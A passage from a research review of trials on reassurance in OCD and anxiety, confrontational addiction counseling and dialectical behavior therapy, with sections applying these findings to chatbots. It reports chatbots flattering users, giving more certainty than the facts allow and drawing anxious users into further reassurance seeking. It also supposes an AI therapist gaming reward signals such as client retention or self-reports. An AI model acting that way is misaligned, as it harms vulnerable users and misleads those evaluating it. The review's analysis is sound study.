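Trials that change relatives' behavior give stronger evidence. In Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), a therapist works only with the parents. In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to SPACE or to cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). The 64 children in the SPACE group had no contact with the therapist. According to Hicklin, in *Supportive parenting can reduce child's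 anxiety*, the other 60 had CBT themselves, and their parents received only information about it. Both treatments had twelve sessions, and 78% of families completed all the sessions and assessments, with no significant difference between the groups.

The researchers tested whether SPACE was noninferior to CBT, meaning no worse by more than an acceptable margin. SPACE met that standard on ratings by parents, children and independent evaluators. According to Newswise, evaluators who did not know which treatment each child had received judged that about 60% of the children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder. Symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group.

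These results suggest that parents' behavior contributes to a child's anxiety and isn't just a result of it, since the therapist could affect the SPACE children only through their parents. But the trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time. Accommodation also fell further with SPACE than with CBT, while anxiety improved about equally. CBT may reduce anxiety in a different way, or the extra reduction in accommodation may have made little difference. Lebowitz also developed SPACE, so trials by other teams would be useful.

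A later analysis of the same children suggests that the better treatment depended on the family. In *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to search 39 characteristics for predictors of which treatment would work better for which children. One was parental negativity, which observers scored while parent and child worked on difficult puzzles. CBT reduced anxiety more when parental negativity was low. SPACE did better when it was high, but only among children who also had higher levels of the hormone oxytocin. Children who happened to get the treatment predicted to suit them improved by 13.0 points on parents' ratings, compared with 8.5 for the rest. The difference on the children's own ratings was about one point and could easily be due to chance. The search covered many characteristics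 in a small sample, so these predictors need testing in a new one.

*Randomized trial comparing standard versus light intensity parent training for anxious youth* (Storch, Guzick and colleagues, 2024) reports the second SPACE trial, with 68 young people with anxiety, OCD or both. Their parents had either twelve video sessions or a book and four sessions, and the response rates were 70% and 68%, respectively. Changes in accommodation were related to anxiety at the end of treatment in both groups, which fits the theory, but this trial also had no untreated group. Veeva's *Parent based treatment for adolescent anxiety* describes a registered trial for adolescents that compares SPACE with a different program of parent education and support. It could help show whether SPACE's particular method matters or whether any regular help for parents would be enough.

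The evidence on family-targeted treatment for OCD is mixed. Pellegrini and colleagues summarize a review of 29 studies in which targeting the family led to greater improvement in patients' daily functioning but not in their symptoms. A review of 37 studies of children found no significant extra benefit from adding family-targeted treatment. A review of 16 studies of adults found that family-based therapy reduced symptoms more than individual therapy did.

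### What parents say instead

SPACE teaches parents a supportive response to use instead of going silent or telling the child to stop worrying. The response acknowledges the child's fear and expresses confidence that the child can cope with it. When a child asks for the tenth time whether dinner is safe, a parent might give no information about the food and say, "I can see you're really worried, and I know you can handle not being sure."

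*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the protocol for a Dutch study, describes the treatment's steps. Parents first learn the reasoning behind the program and practice supportive responses. They then list the ways they accommodate the child's symptoms, choose one to change, and make a detailed plan. Before starting, they tell the child about the plan in a letter. After succeeding with one change, they choose another.

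Extra sessions prepare parents for the child's reaction, which can be fierce. In Pellegrini and colleagues' analysis, 42% of caregivers feared at least once a week what would happen if they didn't accommodate. The letter probably helps, because a child who knows the plan is less likely to think a refusal means the parent has stopped caring. An AI therapist could make a similar agreement with a client before first declining to answer a question.

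Parents and children in the SPACE trial rated both treatments as highly satisfactory, so withholding reassurance does not have to make families unhappy with treatment. But they were rating a whole course of treatment, and most of the children had improved. A child might have given a very different rating on the first evening that a parent declined to give reassurance.

### When reassurance is the right answer

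Most questions about safety are not compulsions. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* describes reassurance-seeking as a problem when the need for it continues after the person has an answer. Someone who learns that a mole is harmless and stops thinking about it does not have this problem.

Comfort can also help less than exposure without being harmful. Dunning, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, argue that some well-meant help may prolong anxiety in young people. For example, a therapist who only sympathizes with a child's terror of strangers may strengthen the child's belief that talking to them is impossible. But they acknowledge that this concern is mostly theoretical and cite a large study in which about half of anxious young people improved meaningfully with supportive therapy, which relies on empathetic listening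 and a good relationship. In another trial they cite, 57.3% of young people given exposure-based CBT responded, compared with 19.2% of those given relaxation.

Dunning and colleagues borrow four tests for whether a way of calming down has become a form of avoidance. It counts as avoidance if it keeps the person from disproving the fear, takes up too much attention, makes the person believe it is what keeps them safe, or becomes excessive or rigid. For example, when a child is anxious about schoolwork, they consider it coping to listen to music for a few minutes and then return to the work, but avoidance to spend the whole evening searching for new songs.

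Reading one comforting sentence is not enough to apply any of these tests. "That handle is very unlikely to make you ill" may end one user's questions and prompt more from another, and both may rate it highly at the time. A rule against ever reassuring people would also do harm, for example if a cancer patient who had found a new lump was taught to tolerate uncertainty instead of being examined.

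### Chatbots as a source of reassurance

Relatives can give only so much reassurance, because they get tired, refuse or join the treatment. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots lack these limits and can act as "digital accommodation". A user can ask at any hour and have the answer rephrased until it fits the exact doubt. Models trained on human ratings tend to be sycophantic, which could worsen the problem.

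Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, examined 100 posts mentioning "AI" or "ChatGPT" in a Reddit forum on OCD. Thirty-one described compulsions involving AI, 35 described obsessions about it, and 38 discussed other matters, with some posts in more than one group. The compulsions were asking for reassurance, confessing, and having the chatbot make decisions. Some people had turned to a chatbot to avoid bothering their parents or friends. One poster, who had started asking ChatGPT instead of friends, suspected that the friends now thought the OCD had improved.

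One person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions and would not give way, while another said that a chatbot had encouraged compulsions. Most posts were negative about AI, but one person said that its reassurance always ended the spiral. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer a question a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours.

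The posts show that some people use chatbots in this way and dislike doing so. They cannot show how common this is, because people choose whether to post, and those who asked once and felt better have little reason to. The forum's members often warn each other against reassurance, which may also influence what people post. Barkhuff coded the posts alone, took the first 100 that the site ranked as relevant, and could not verify anyone's diagnosis. The posts also cannot show that chatbots made anyone's OCD worse, since people whose symptoms were already worsening may have used chatbots more.

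### Tests of chatbot replies

For a thesis, Wang took 360 prompts from Reddit posts seeking reassurance about health, decisions, relationships and similar worries, and gave each to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained behaviors likely to feed or interrupt the cycle of reassurance seeking.

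| Behavior in the reply | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more certainty than the facts allow | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Tells the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Draws the user into further discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Admits uncertainty or limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Names the reassurance-seeking pattern | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

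Many replies did both. One user feared developing ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 gave that reassurance, recommended seeing a doctor once, and explained that reassurance helps only briefly. It then offered to go through the symptoms that frightened the user, which invited the user to seek more reassurance. In contrast, Claude declined to reassure a user that ending a ten-year relationship was not a mistake, and suggested that the need for outside validation might be part of what the user had to work on.

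The high percentages in the first row probably overstate the problem. GPT-5.4, which scored the replies, labeled its own answer about ALS excessively certain, although worrying about the disease does not cause it. The test also used single prompts, so it couldn't show whether a user would have asked the same question again. Three people checked how GPT-5.4 selected the posts, but Wang did not run a similar check on its scoring. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute rates, although GPT-5.4 may have favored replies in its own style.

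Other researchers have designed tests in which simulated users repeatedly seek reassurance. In one script from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a user with OCD keeps asking for reassurance that a feared outcome won't happen, to test whether the chatbot keeps providing it or gently limits it. In another, the user comes to rely on the chatbot as the main way of managing anxiety. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses a language model to play patients who press for the same assurance in different words. Such tests can detect a chatbot that withholds reassurance at first but later provides it. They can't measure how its responses affect a patient's anxiety, because the patients are simulated.

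Evidence on anxiety in real AI users is still limited. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. As with family accommodation, distress may lead people to seek reassurance.

Zaboski and colleagues write that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure depends on. They propose experiments that vary the properties of an answer, such as how quickly it arrives and how certain it sounds, while keeping its source the same. If their theory is right, a fast and certain answer should interfere with learning equally whether it comes from a chatbot or a spouse.

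## Trials of confrontational counseling in addiction treatment

For several decades, many American addiction counselors deliberately upset their clients, expecting the distress to lead to recovery. Exposure therapists also ask clients to tolerate distress, but trials of confrontational counseling had very different results from trials of exposure therapy.

### How confrontation became a treatment

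White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, trace confrontational counseling to a theory about denial, the refusal to recognize that one has a problem. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychiatrist Harry Tiebout argued that alcoholics had inflated egos and defenses so strong that they could not see their own condition. Ordinary therapy seemed too gentle to overcome these defenses, so the counselor's job was to break them down.

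In 1958, Charles Dederich, sober for less than a year, started a discussion group in Ocean Park, California, that became Synanon, the first therapeutic community led by former addicts. In a therapeutic community, people recovering from addiction treat one another. Synanon's main activity was the Game, a leaderless session in which members attacked and ridiculed each other. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American programs had modeled themselves on Synanon. Some early communities shaved residents' heads or made them wear diapers or humiliating signs. At Hazelden, a treatment center in Minnesota, patients took turns in a "hot seat" while the group assessed them against a list of 23 traits, 22 of which were defects.

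Synanon's members could attack as well as be attacked, and they had a close community around them afterwards. White and Miller argue that confrontational counseling became more dangerous when professionals adopted it, because clients could not confront their counselors in return and some clients had been ordered into treatment. Hazelden had given it up by 1985, but in a 2001 survey, 46% of treatment staff still wanted more confrontation.

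Research also failed to support the theory behind confrontational counseling. Researchers never found a personality that people with addictions share, and in one group of patients, those with more denial stayed in treatment longer and had better outcomes. White and Miller suggest that counselors were producing the denial they saw. Most people become defensive when someone accuses them, and a counselor who mistakes the defensiveness for denial will confront them harder.

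### A trial with 42 problem drinkers

William Miller, the psychologist who co-wrote that history (not the Miller behind the Session Rating Scale), had tested the two styles of counseling directly. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 18 women and 24 men to a confrontational checkup, a client-centered checkup or a waiting list. In the two-session checkup, a counselor went through the results of an assessment of the person's drinking.

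In the confrontational style, counselors challenged any resistance and tried to persuade clients that they needed to change. In the client-centered style, counselors listened, reflected back what they heard and drew out the client's own concerns. The same counselors used both styles, so neither style had the advantage of better counselors.

Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. People given an immediate checkup cut down significantly more than those on the waiting list. White and Miller report that drinking fell by 69% with the client-centered style and 41% with the confrontational style, but this difference was not statistically significant. The randomized comparison therefore doesn't show that confrontation led to more drinking, or that the two styles were equally good. With about 14 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only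 a very large difference (a d of about 1).

Miller and Rose report in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that clients in the client-centered condition argued for changing about twice as much as clients in the confrontational condition and resisted about half as much. Clients were randomly assigned to the conditions, so the counseling style probably caused these differences.

The trial's best-known result, based on coded audiotapes, is that the more a counselor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = .65). The correlation is strong, with about 42% of the variation shared, but counselors may have confronted the clients who were least willing to change, and those clients might have gone on drinking anyway. The same doubt applies to the finding that clients who resisted more also drank more later. The estimate for confrontation is also imprecise,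 since even if it is based on all 42 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about .43 to .80.

### Switching confrontation on and off

An earlier experiment helps clarify whether therapists' confrontation provokes clients' resistance or the reverse. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, first coded videotaped therapy sessions. Clients were more likely to resist or refuse just after the therapist had taught or confronted them, and less likely just after the therapist had supported them or helped them to talk.

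The researchers then had therapists alternate between periods with and without teaching and confronting, an ABAB design in which each client serves as their own comparison. Clients became more noncompliant when therapists taught and confronted more. Because the therapists followed a planned schedule, the result can't be explained by their confronting clients who were already being difficult. The experiment measured only clients' immediate reactions, not whether they got better.

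A therapist can learn something from a client's resistance within minutes. *Observation of client resistance*, a study of 27 families who needed help managing a child's behavior, found that coded resistance was related to whether a family completed treatment and to how therapists rated the outcome. Open resistance can also be a sign of a rupture, which is a strain in the alliance between client and therapist.

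Teaching clients provoked resistance, as confronting them did, which is why the experiment's subtitle calls the result a paradox for the behavior modifier. A therapist can't do exposure without explaining it and giving instructions. A program that treated every objection as the therapist's mistake would soon stop teaching clients anything they didn't want to hear.

### Four decades of trials

White and Miller reviewed forty years of research and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helps people with addictions. The table lists some of the trials they reviewed.

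| Who took part | What confrontation was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 46 inpatients in Norway | Usual treatment without an added encounter group | No significant difference in drinking after six months |
| 100 offenders in Canada | Usual institutional treatment | No better overall; offenders with low self-esteem reoffended more |
| 137 older American veterans | A program with empathic staff that aimed to build self-esteem | Less than half the abstinence rate after a year |
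| Patients shown videos of themselves drunk | Treatment without the videos | 56% dropped out, compared with 10% |
| 130 relatives and friends of people refusing treatment | Behavioral training for the relatives and friends | 70% of those preparing a surprise confrontation never held it; about a third as many drinkers entered treatment |

In one trial, judges randomly assigned drunk-driving offenders to attend or not attend a panel where people described how a drunk driver had devastated their lives. In exit interviews, offenders generally said they felt ashamed, guilty and humiliated. Attending made no difference to whether first offenders drove drunk again, but repeat offenders who attended reoffended more than those who did not.

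White and Miller did not pool the results statistically. Miller was not a neutral reviewer, because he had developed the main alternative to confrontation. Several of the trials were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the veterans' programs differed in other ways besides how much staff confronted patients. Still, different teams tested different kinds of confrontation, often expecting it to work, and it repeatedly failed to improve outcomes. The evidence that confrontation does harm is weaker, since much of it comes from dropout figures and subgroups.

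### Why pressure might backfire

Most people who drink too much have reasons both to stop and to carry on. A woman might drink wine to get to sleep but hate that her daughter has noticed. If a counselor tells her she has to stop, she is likely to argue that she sleeps badly without it and that her friends drink more. Hearing herself argue for drinking may make her more convinced. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat.

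Motivational interviewing, which Miller first described in 1983, tries to reverse the roles. The counselor might ask the woman what her daughter has noticed, so that the woman herself gives the reasons for drinking less. Researchers call such statements change talk, and arguments for staying the same sustain talk.

For this explanation to hold, a counselor's behavior must affect what clients say, and what clients say must be related to what they do later. The two experiments support the first condition. A meta-analysis summarized in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* also found that advising, confronting and directing were associated with more sustain talk. The recommended techniques of motivational interviewing were associated with more change talk, but also with more sustain talk, which the theory did not predict. Perhaps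 clients who feel free to talk will give reasons both for and against changing.

The evidence for the second step is weaker. In the same meta-analysis, the amount of change talk did not predict later behavior, although its share of all change and sustain talk did. More sustain talk was associated with slightly worse outcomes. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which includes a trial on harmful drinking in Goa, India, cites two meta-analyses that found that clients' arguments against change predict outcomes, while their arguments for it do not. A program rewarded each time a client said "I'm going to cut down" could therefore collect many such statements without reducing anyone's drinking.

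How a client's commitment develops over a session may matter more than how often they express it. Miller and Rose describe a trial in which adding a session of motivational interviewing to drug treatment did not help on average. The linguist Paul Amrhein rated how strongly clients committed to giving up drugs at each stage of the session. Commitment rose steadily among the 72% who did well over the following year, but among the rest it fell at two points, when the therapist presented the assessment results and when they asked for a plan. Miller's manual required therapists to complete both steps in the one session, whether or not the client was ready. Amrhein compared the groups after their outcomes were known, so the pattern needs confirming, but it suggests that even a gentle method can put pressure on clients when the therapist has to follow a script.

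Motivational interviewing has modest effects. According to *Fresh Start*, a trial of adding virtual reality to it, meta-analyses found an advantage over no treatment or a placebo of d = 0.25 to 0.53, and newer analyses of individual participants' data suggest that the effects on drinking are smaller and shorter-lived. *Effectiveness of brief motivational interviewing for alcohol misuse* (Ho, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 randomized trials and found that drinking generally fell but the benefit often faded after 6 to 12 months. In *Effectiveness of a Motivational Interviewing-Based Intervention in Decreasing Risky Alcohol Use*, a Spanish trial with 268 primary-care patients, risky drinking after a year was about 16 percentage points less common with motivational interviewing than with health advice (95% confidence interval 5 to 28), though patients and staff knew which treatment each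 patient received.

Motivational interviewing, which draws out a client's own arguments for change, does about as well as other full treatments. In Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions based on motivational interviewing had similar results to twelve sessions of either of two other therapies. It is therefore a reasonable way to treat addiction, though it isn't clear that drawing out the client's arguments is what makes treatment work.

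### When a challenge helps

People who have been confronted about their drinking or drug use tend to describe the confrontation as helpful when it came from someone they trusted and brought hope or practical support, and as unhelpful when it was hostile or hypocritical. In *Relatives' Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use*, van den Bulck, Rozema and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 relatives of older drinkers in the Netherlands. The relatives valued practitioners who were empathetic but would confront a client when necessary. The study did not test these opinions against drinking outcomes.

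White and Miller accept part of this reply. They distinguish confrontation as a style from confrontation as a goal, which is to help clients face their situation. In a Romanian trial, patients watched videos of themselves in severe alcohol withdrawal while someone explained the symptoms, and fewer of them relapsed than in the comparison group. The earlier video trials had found no benefit. The explanation may account for the different result, but the researcher who treated the patients also collected the follow-up data. Dialectical behavior therapy, developed for people at high risk of suicide, likewise pairs acceptance with pressure to change.

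Some clients, however, do well with a therapist who takes charge. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) combined 13 controlled studies with a total of 1,208 patients. Highly reactant patients did better with less directive therapists, a large effect (d = 0.79), and patients low in reactance did better with more directive ones, though to a lesser degree. An earlier version of the analysis, *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011), contrasts two patients. One was a woman who opened her third session by asking what to do now. The other was a cocaine user, sent by his lawyer, who sat through two sessions in sullen silence. He might leave therapy if given an exercise that the woman would welcome.

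Few of the studies in the earlier analysis measured both reactance and directiveness directly. Some inferred reactance from a diagnosis, or directiveness from the treatment manual. Beutler and colleagues count exposure and role-play as directive methods, so a directive therapist need not be harsh. Their results support giving clear instructions to clients who want them, but they don't support humiliating anyone.

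### What separates this distress from exposure

A client in exposure therapy and a patient in the hot seat might be equally upset. The client who touched the clinic's door handle had agreed to do it, knew why, could ask for an easier step, and learned something about the fear by waiting. In the hot seat, other people chose the subject and set the pace. The exercise was based on the idea that the patient had a defective character, and it did not test any belief the patient could revise.

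Consent alone is not enough. Synanon's early members joined by choice, and more than 2,000 people without addictions paid to take part in its groups. No trial has varied consent, rationale, pace and learning separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) provides some indirect evidence on choice. It pooled 53 studies and found that clients who got the kind of therapy they preferred had somewhat better outcomes (d = 0.28) than clients who did not, whose odds of dropping out were about 1.8 times as high.

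A bad rating right after a confrontational counseling session would have been a correct warning. None of these trials is known to have collected session ratings, but Beutler and colleagues note that clients seldom see themselves as the source of their opposition and often blame the therapy or other people. A resisting client would therefore probably have rated the counselor poorly, and an AI therapist trained on such ratings would have learned to stop confronting clients. Ratings collected only at the end of treatment could have missed the problem, because more than half of the confronted patients in the video trial had left by then.

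The client at the door handle might also give the therapist 2 out of 5, and a developer who had only that number could not distinguish the two cases. It would help to ask whether the client understood the purpose of the task, felt free to refuse it, and would be willing to do it again.

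## Trials of dialectical behavior therapy

Confrontational counselors pressed clients to change and offered them little acceptance. Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) trains therapists to combine acceptance with pressure to change, and one DBT trial comes close to testing acceptance without that pressure.

### Why DBT combines acceptance and change

In the 1970s, the psychologist Marsha Linehan began working with people who repeatedly harmed themselves or attempted suicide. Many had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable relationships, impulsive behavior and intense, fast-changing emotions. Linehan started with behavior therapy because she assumed these clients lacked the skills to solve the problems that made them want to die.

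Dimeff and Linehan (2008) report in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Abusers* that many clients were so sensitive to criticism that a push to change made them shut down or storm out, and a few attacked the therapist. When therapists instead encouraged clients to accept their distress, clients concluded that the therapist was ignoring their suffering and became enraged or hopeless.

Linehan also had personal reasons to doubt that compassion was enough. According to *First do no harm*, a study of negative experiences of DBT, her memoir describes a psychiatric hospital stay in which the staff's efforts to help reinforced her suicidal behavior. Their help had an effect similar to reassurance in OCD.

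"Dialectical" refers to the synthesis of two opposites, here acceptance and change. Standard DBT consists of weekly individual therapy, a weekly class in skills such as tolerating distress, phone coaching between sessions, and a weekly meeting where therapists support each other.

### Validation and its levels

Linehan distinguishes six levels of validation, which means conveying to a client that their response makes sense. The examples below are invented and involve a client who used heroin after a quarrel with her sister.

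| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays close attention | Listens to the whole story of the quarrel |
| 2 | Reflects back what the client said | "You felt she had given up on you." |
| 3 | Puts into words what the client has not said | "I wonder if you were ashamed as well as angry." |
| 4 | Explains the response by the client's history or biology | "You heard that all through childhood, so it still stings." |
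| 5 | Shows that the response makes sense in the present situation | "Most people would be hurt by that." |
| 6 | Is genuine and treats the client as a capable equal | "I think you'd want a straight answer, so here's mine." |

The therapist can validate this client's hurt without agreeing that she is a lost cause, and can acknowledge that heroin numbed the hurt for an hour without approving of her drug use. A sycophantic chatbot might validate the hurt, agree that she is a lost cause, and approve of the drug use.

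### A session after a lapse

Suppose this client had gone eleven days without heroin before she used on Saturday. On Monday she wants to talk about her sister, not the heroin. The therapist suggests the two may be connected and offers to spend the second half of the hour on her sister if they first work out what happened on Saturday.

They go through the day in order. She had slept badly and skipped lunch. At three o'clock her sister phoned and called her a lost cause. She felt ashamed, thought "She's right," drove to a friend's apartment and used.

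"Most people would be hurt by that," the therapist says.

"Well, I've blown it now. I might as well carry on."

"You could, but that's a lot of heroin just to prove your sister right."

The client laughs in spite of herself. She agrees to delete the friend's number and to phone the therapist before she gets in the car next time.

Going through Saturday step by step is a chain analysis, which looks for points where the client could have acted differently. The joke is irreverent communication, a blunt or unexpected remark meant to shift a client out of a fixed position. It depends on trust, and someone who read only that line might reasonably call it cruel. The offer to discuss the sister afterwards is contingency management, in which something the client wants follows useful behavior. HMP Global Learning Network's *DBT founder sees much success with a treatment built through failure* reports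 that Linehan used only rewards in contingency management and never punished drug use.

DBT's approach to abstinence has the same two sides. The therapist asks the client to commit to stopping drug use immediately, for as long as the client is certain she can manage, even if that is only five minutes, and then to renew the commitment. If the client lapses, she and the therapist treat it as a problem to solve rather than a failure.

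### The 2002 trial: validation with less pressure to change

In *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step* (2002), Linehan's team tested whether clients need the push to change. The participants were 23 heroin-dependent women with borderline personality disorder. Kwon (2025) reports in *Identifying Mechanisms of Change in Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Use Disorders* that 11 were randomly assigned to DBT and 12 to the comparison treatment. Both treatments lasted a year. All the women took LAAM, a long-acting substitute for heroin, and gave urine samples three times a week.

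In the comparison treatment, therapists used the main acceptance strategies of DBT in a warm, supportive atmosphere. Psychiatric Times' *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Patients Dually Diagnosed With Borderline Personality Disorder* describes this therapy as based purely on acceptance, with no direct emphasis on changing behavior. The women also had to attend a weekly Narcotics Anonymous meeting at the clinic. The therapists, who were also members, led the meeting.

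| Outcome | DBT (11 women) | Validation plus 12-step (12 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed for the full year | 64% | 100% |
| Opioid use compared with the start | Fell | Fell |
| Opioid use in the last four months of treatment | Stayed down | Rose significantly |
| Opioid-positive urine tests four months after treatment | 27% | 33% |
| Psychological symptoms | Improved | Improved |
| Accuracy of self-reported opioid use | Higher | Lower |

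The validation group's retention of all 12 women for a year was remarkable. *How Does Dialectical Behavior Therapy Facilitate Treatment Retention Among Individuals* (2007) puts dropout among people with both conditions at close to 80% in centers that treat mental illness and addiction together. DBT's 64% retention was low only compared with the validation group's. Dimeff and Linehan report that DBT also kept 64% in an earlier trial with 28 drug-dependent women, compared with 27% for usual care.

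The difference in retention still depends on very few people. At 64% retention, seven of the 11 women in DBT stayed and four left. If four of the 23 women were going to leave whatever treatment they got, chance alone would put all four in the DBT group about 4% of the time. In *Psychological therapies for people with borderline personality disorder*, Binks, Fenton and colleagues (2009) calculated that women in DBT were 7.58 times as likely to leave early, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 132, so they found no clear difference. Their ratio matches three departures rather than four, and that difference of one woman raises the probability that all the departures would fall in the DBT group by chance to about 9%.

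The results on drug use favor DBT, but only for part of the time. Drug use rose in the validation group during the last four months of treatment, which fits Linehan's view that acceptance alone leaves the problem in place. But four months after treatment ended, the proportion of positive tests was low in both groups and differed by only six percentage points. Uneven dropout makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the women who leave treatment may be the heaviest users.

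The trial also didn't test validation alone. Narcotics Anonymous asks its members to give up drugs, so the women in the validation group faced some pressure to change. Their therapists also validated behavior only if it served the woman's long-term goals. The DBT group got skills classes and phone coaching as well as more pressure, so if DBT did protect against the late rise in drug use, the skills may have been responsible.

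Even so, the trial shows the risk of using attendance as a reward. An AI therapist rewarded for keeping its clients in treatment would have received the maximum reward for the validation treatment, including during the four months when drug use was rising.

The difference in self-report accuracy also matters for delayed rewards. Women in DBT may have reported their drug use more accurately because DBT clients record it daily on a diary card, or because their therapists treated lapses as problems to solve. Women in the validation group may have been reluctant to disappoint a warm therapist. Whatever the reason, a treatment can affect how accurately clients report a problem as well as the problem itself. If a program were rewarded based on self-reports, it could increase its reward by making clients less candid.

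Linehan's team later ran a larger trial with 125 people who had borderline personality disorder and opioid dependence. Kwon reports that opioid and cocaine use fell with both DBT and drug counseling, while depression and anxiety fell further with DBT. This suggests that people can reduce their drug use without DBT, but it doesn't overturn the 2002 result, which came from a comparison with validation therapy. Giannelli, Gold and colleagues (2019), in *Dialectical behaviour therapy and 12-step programmes for substance use disorder*, pooled three small trials and found no significant advantage for DBT over 12-step programs. Two of the three compared DBT with usual care, so that conclusion was based only on the 23 women in the 2002 trial.

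### Taking DBT apart

In *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk in Individuals* (2015), Linehan, Korslund and colleagues tested whether DBT needs its skills training. They randomly assigned 99 women with borderline personality disorder and recent self-harm or suicide attempts to three groups of 33. One group received standard DBT for a year. Another took the skills class and had a case manager instead of a DBT therapist. The third had individual DBT and a group for activities such as drawing and outings, and their therapists were forbidden to teach DBT skills.

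Suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all three groups. Among women who injured themselves without intending to die, those without skills training did so more often during the treatment year, but not in the year after. Their depression and anxiety also improved more slowly at first, but the difference later disappeared. Skills training may therefore speed up recovery more than it changes eventual outcomes.

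Dropout was 24% in standard DBT, 39% with skills training and a case manager, and 48% with individual therapy and no skills training. Standard DBT had half the dropout rate of individual therapy without skills training even though its rule for counting dropouts was stricter. Clients in standard DBT counted as dropouts if they missed four weeks in a row of either individual or group sessions, while only missed individual sessions counted for clients without skills training. Perhaps clients find it discouraging when a therapist presses them to solve problems but can't teach them how. They may also have found the activities group less worth attending.

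The similar results on suicide attempts have several possible explanations. Everyone who treated the women, including the person prescribing medication, used Linehan's procedure for assessing and managing suicide risk, because the researchers were unwilling to risk a death for the sake of the trial. This shared procedure may explain much of the similarity. Most of the women also entered the trial soon after a crisis, so some would have improved anyway, and the trial had no comparison group without any DBT.

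*What Works in the Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder* uses the trial to argue for reducing expensive therapies to their essential parts, since the women with a case manager did about as well with roughly 32 hours of treatment as the women in standard DBT did with 55. Linehan and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to show that the two treatments are equivalent. In the follow-up year, rates of suicide attempts, emergency visits and hospital admissions were at least twice as high in the case-manager group, although these differences could be due to chance.

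### DBT and other structured treatments

DBT has compared favorably with less specialized care. Linehan and Comtois report in *Two-Year Randomized Controlled Trial and Follow-up of Dialectical Behavior Therapy* that, among 101 women with recent suicidal or self-injuring behavior, those in DBT were half as likely to attempt suicide as those treated by experts in non-behavioral therapy.

Binks and colleagues describe a trial that bears more directly on validation. It compared a DBT-oriented treatment with client-centered therapy, a supportive approach that relies on empathy and lets the client lead. Among the 24 participants, those in the DBT-oriented group were much less likely to harm themselves (risk ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85). The interval is wide, so the true reduction in risk could be as small as 15% or as large as 98%.

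DBT's advantage shrinks when the other treatment is also structured and its therapists know how to manage suicide risk. Linehan and colleagues cite a large 2009 trial that compared DBT with a combination of medication and psychodynamic therapy, which explores the emotions and relationships behind a person's difficulties. Experts in suicide intervention led both treatments, and the trial found no significant difference in suicidality between them.

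The average benefit across trials is small. *Dialectical behaviour therapy in the treatment of borderline personality disorder*, a commentary, summarizes a review of 11 trials with 849 participants. Compared with usual care or other treatments, DBT reduced self-harm by 0.28 standard deviations and depression by 0.34. A difference of 0.28 means that the average person in DBT did better on self-harm than about 61% of the comparison group. The review found no significant difference in anger or suicidal thoughts, but only three trials measured each.

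### Validation in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test validating replies separately from the rest of DBT. Earlier research suggests that validation reduces the intensity of negative emotions and that invalidation, such as telling people they are overreacting, increases it. *The who and what of validation* examined whether these effects are the same for fear, sadness, shame and anger, and whether they are stronger in people who have trouble regulating their emotions.

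The bodily measures gave the theory little support. Changes in heart rate and sweating did not differ significantly by type of emotion or by how much difficulty people had regulating it. Among people whose strongest emotion was anger, heart rate fell when the experimenters invalidated them. That result was only just significant and was one of several tests, so it may be a fluke, but it doesn't fit the idea that invalidation always agitates people. Even a clear calming effect would show only what a reply does within minutes, whereas differences among the women in the 2002 trial took eight months to appear.

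### What to reward

None of these trials isolated the moment-to-moment balance between acceptance and change. They compared year-long packages that differed in several ways at once, and the 2015 trial removed skills training or individual therapy but did not remove validation or pressure to change. Researchers could adapt the design that Patterson and Forgatch used to switch confrontation on and off. Therapists would alternate, on a schedule, between sessions of validation alone and sessions that also pushed for change, and researchers would measure what clients did in the following week.

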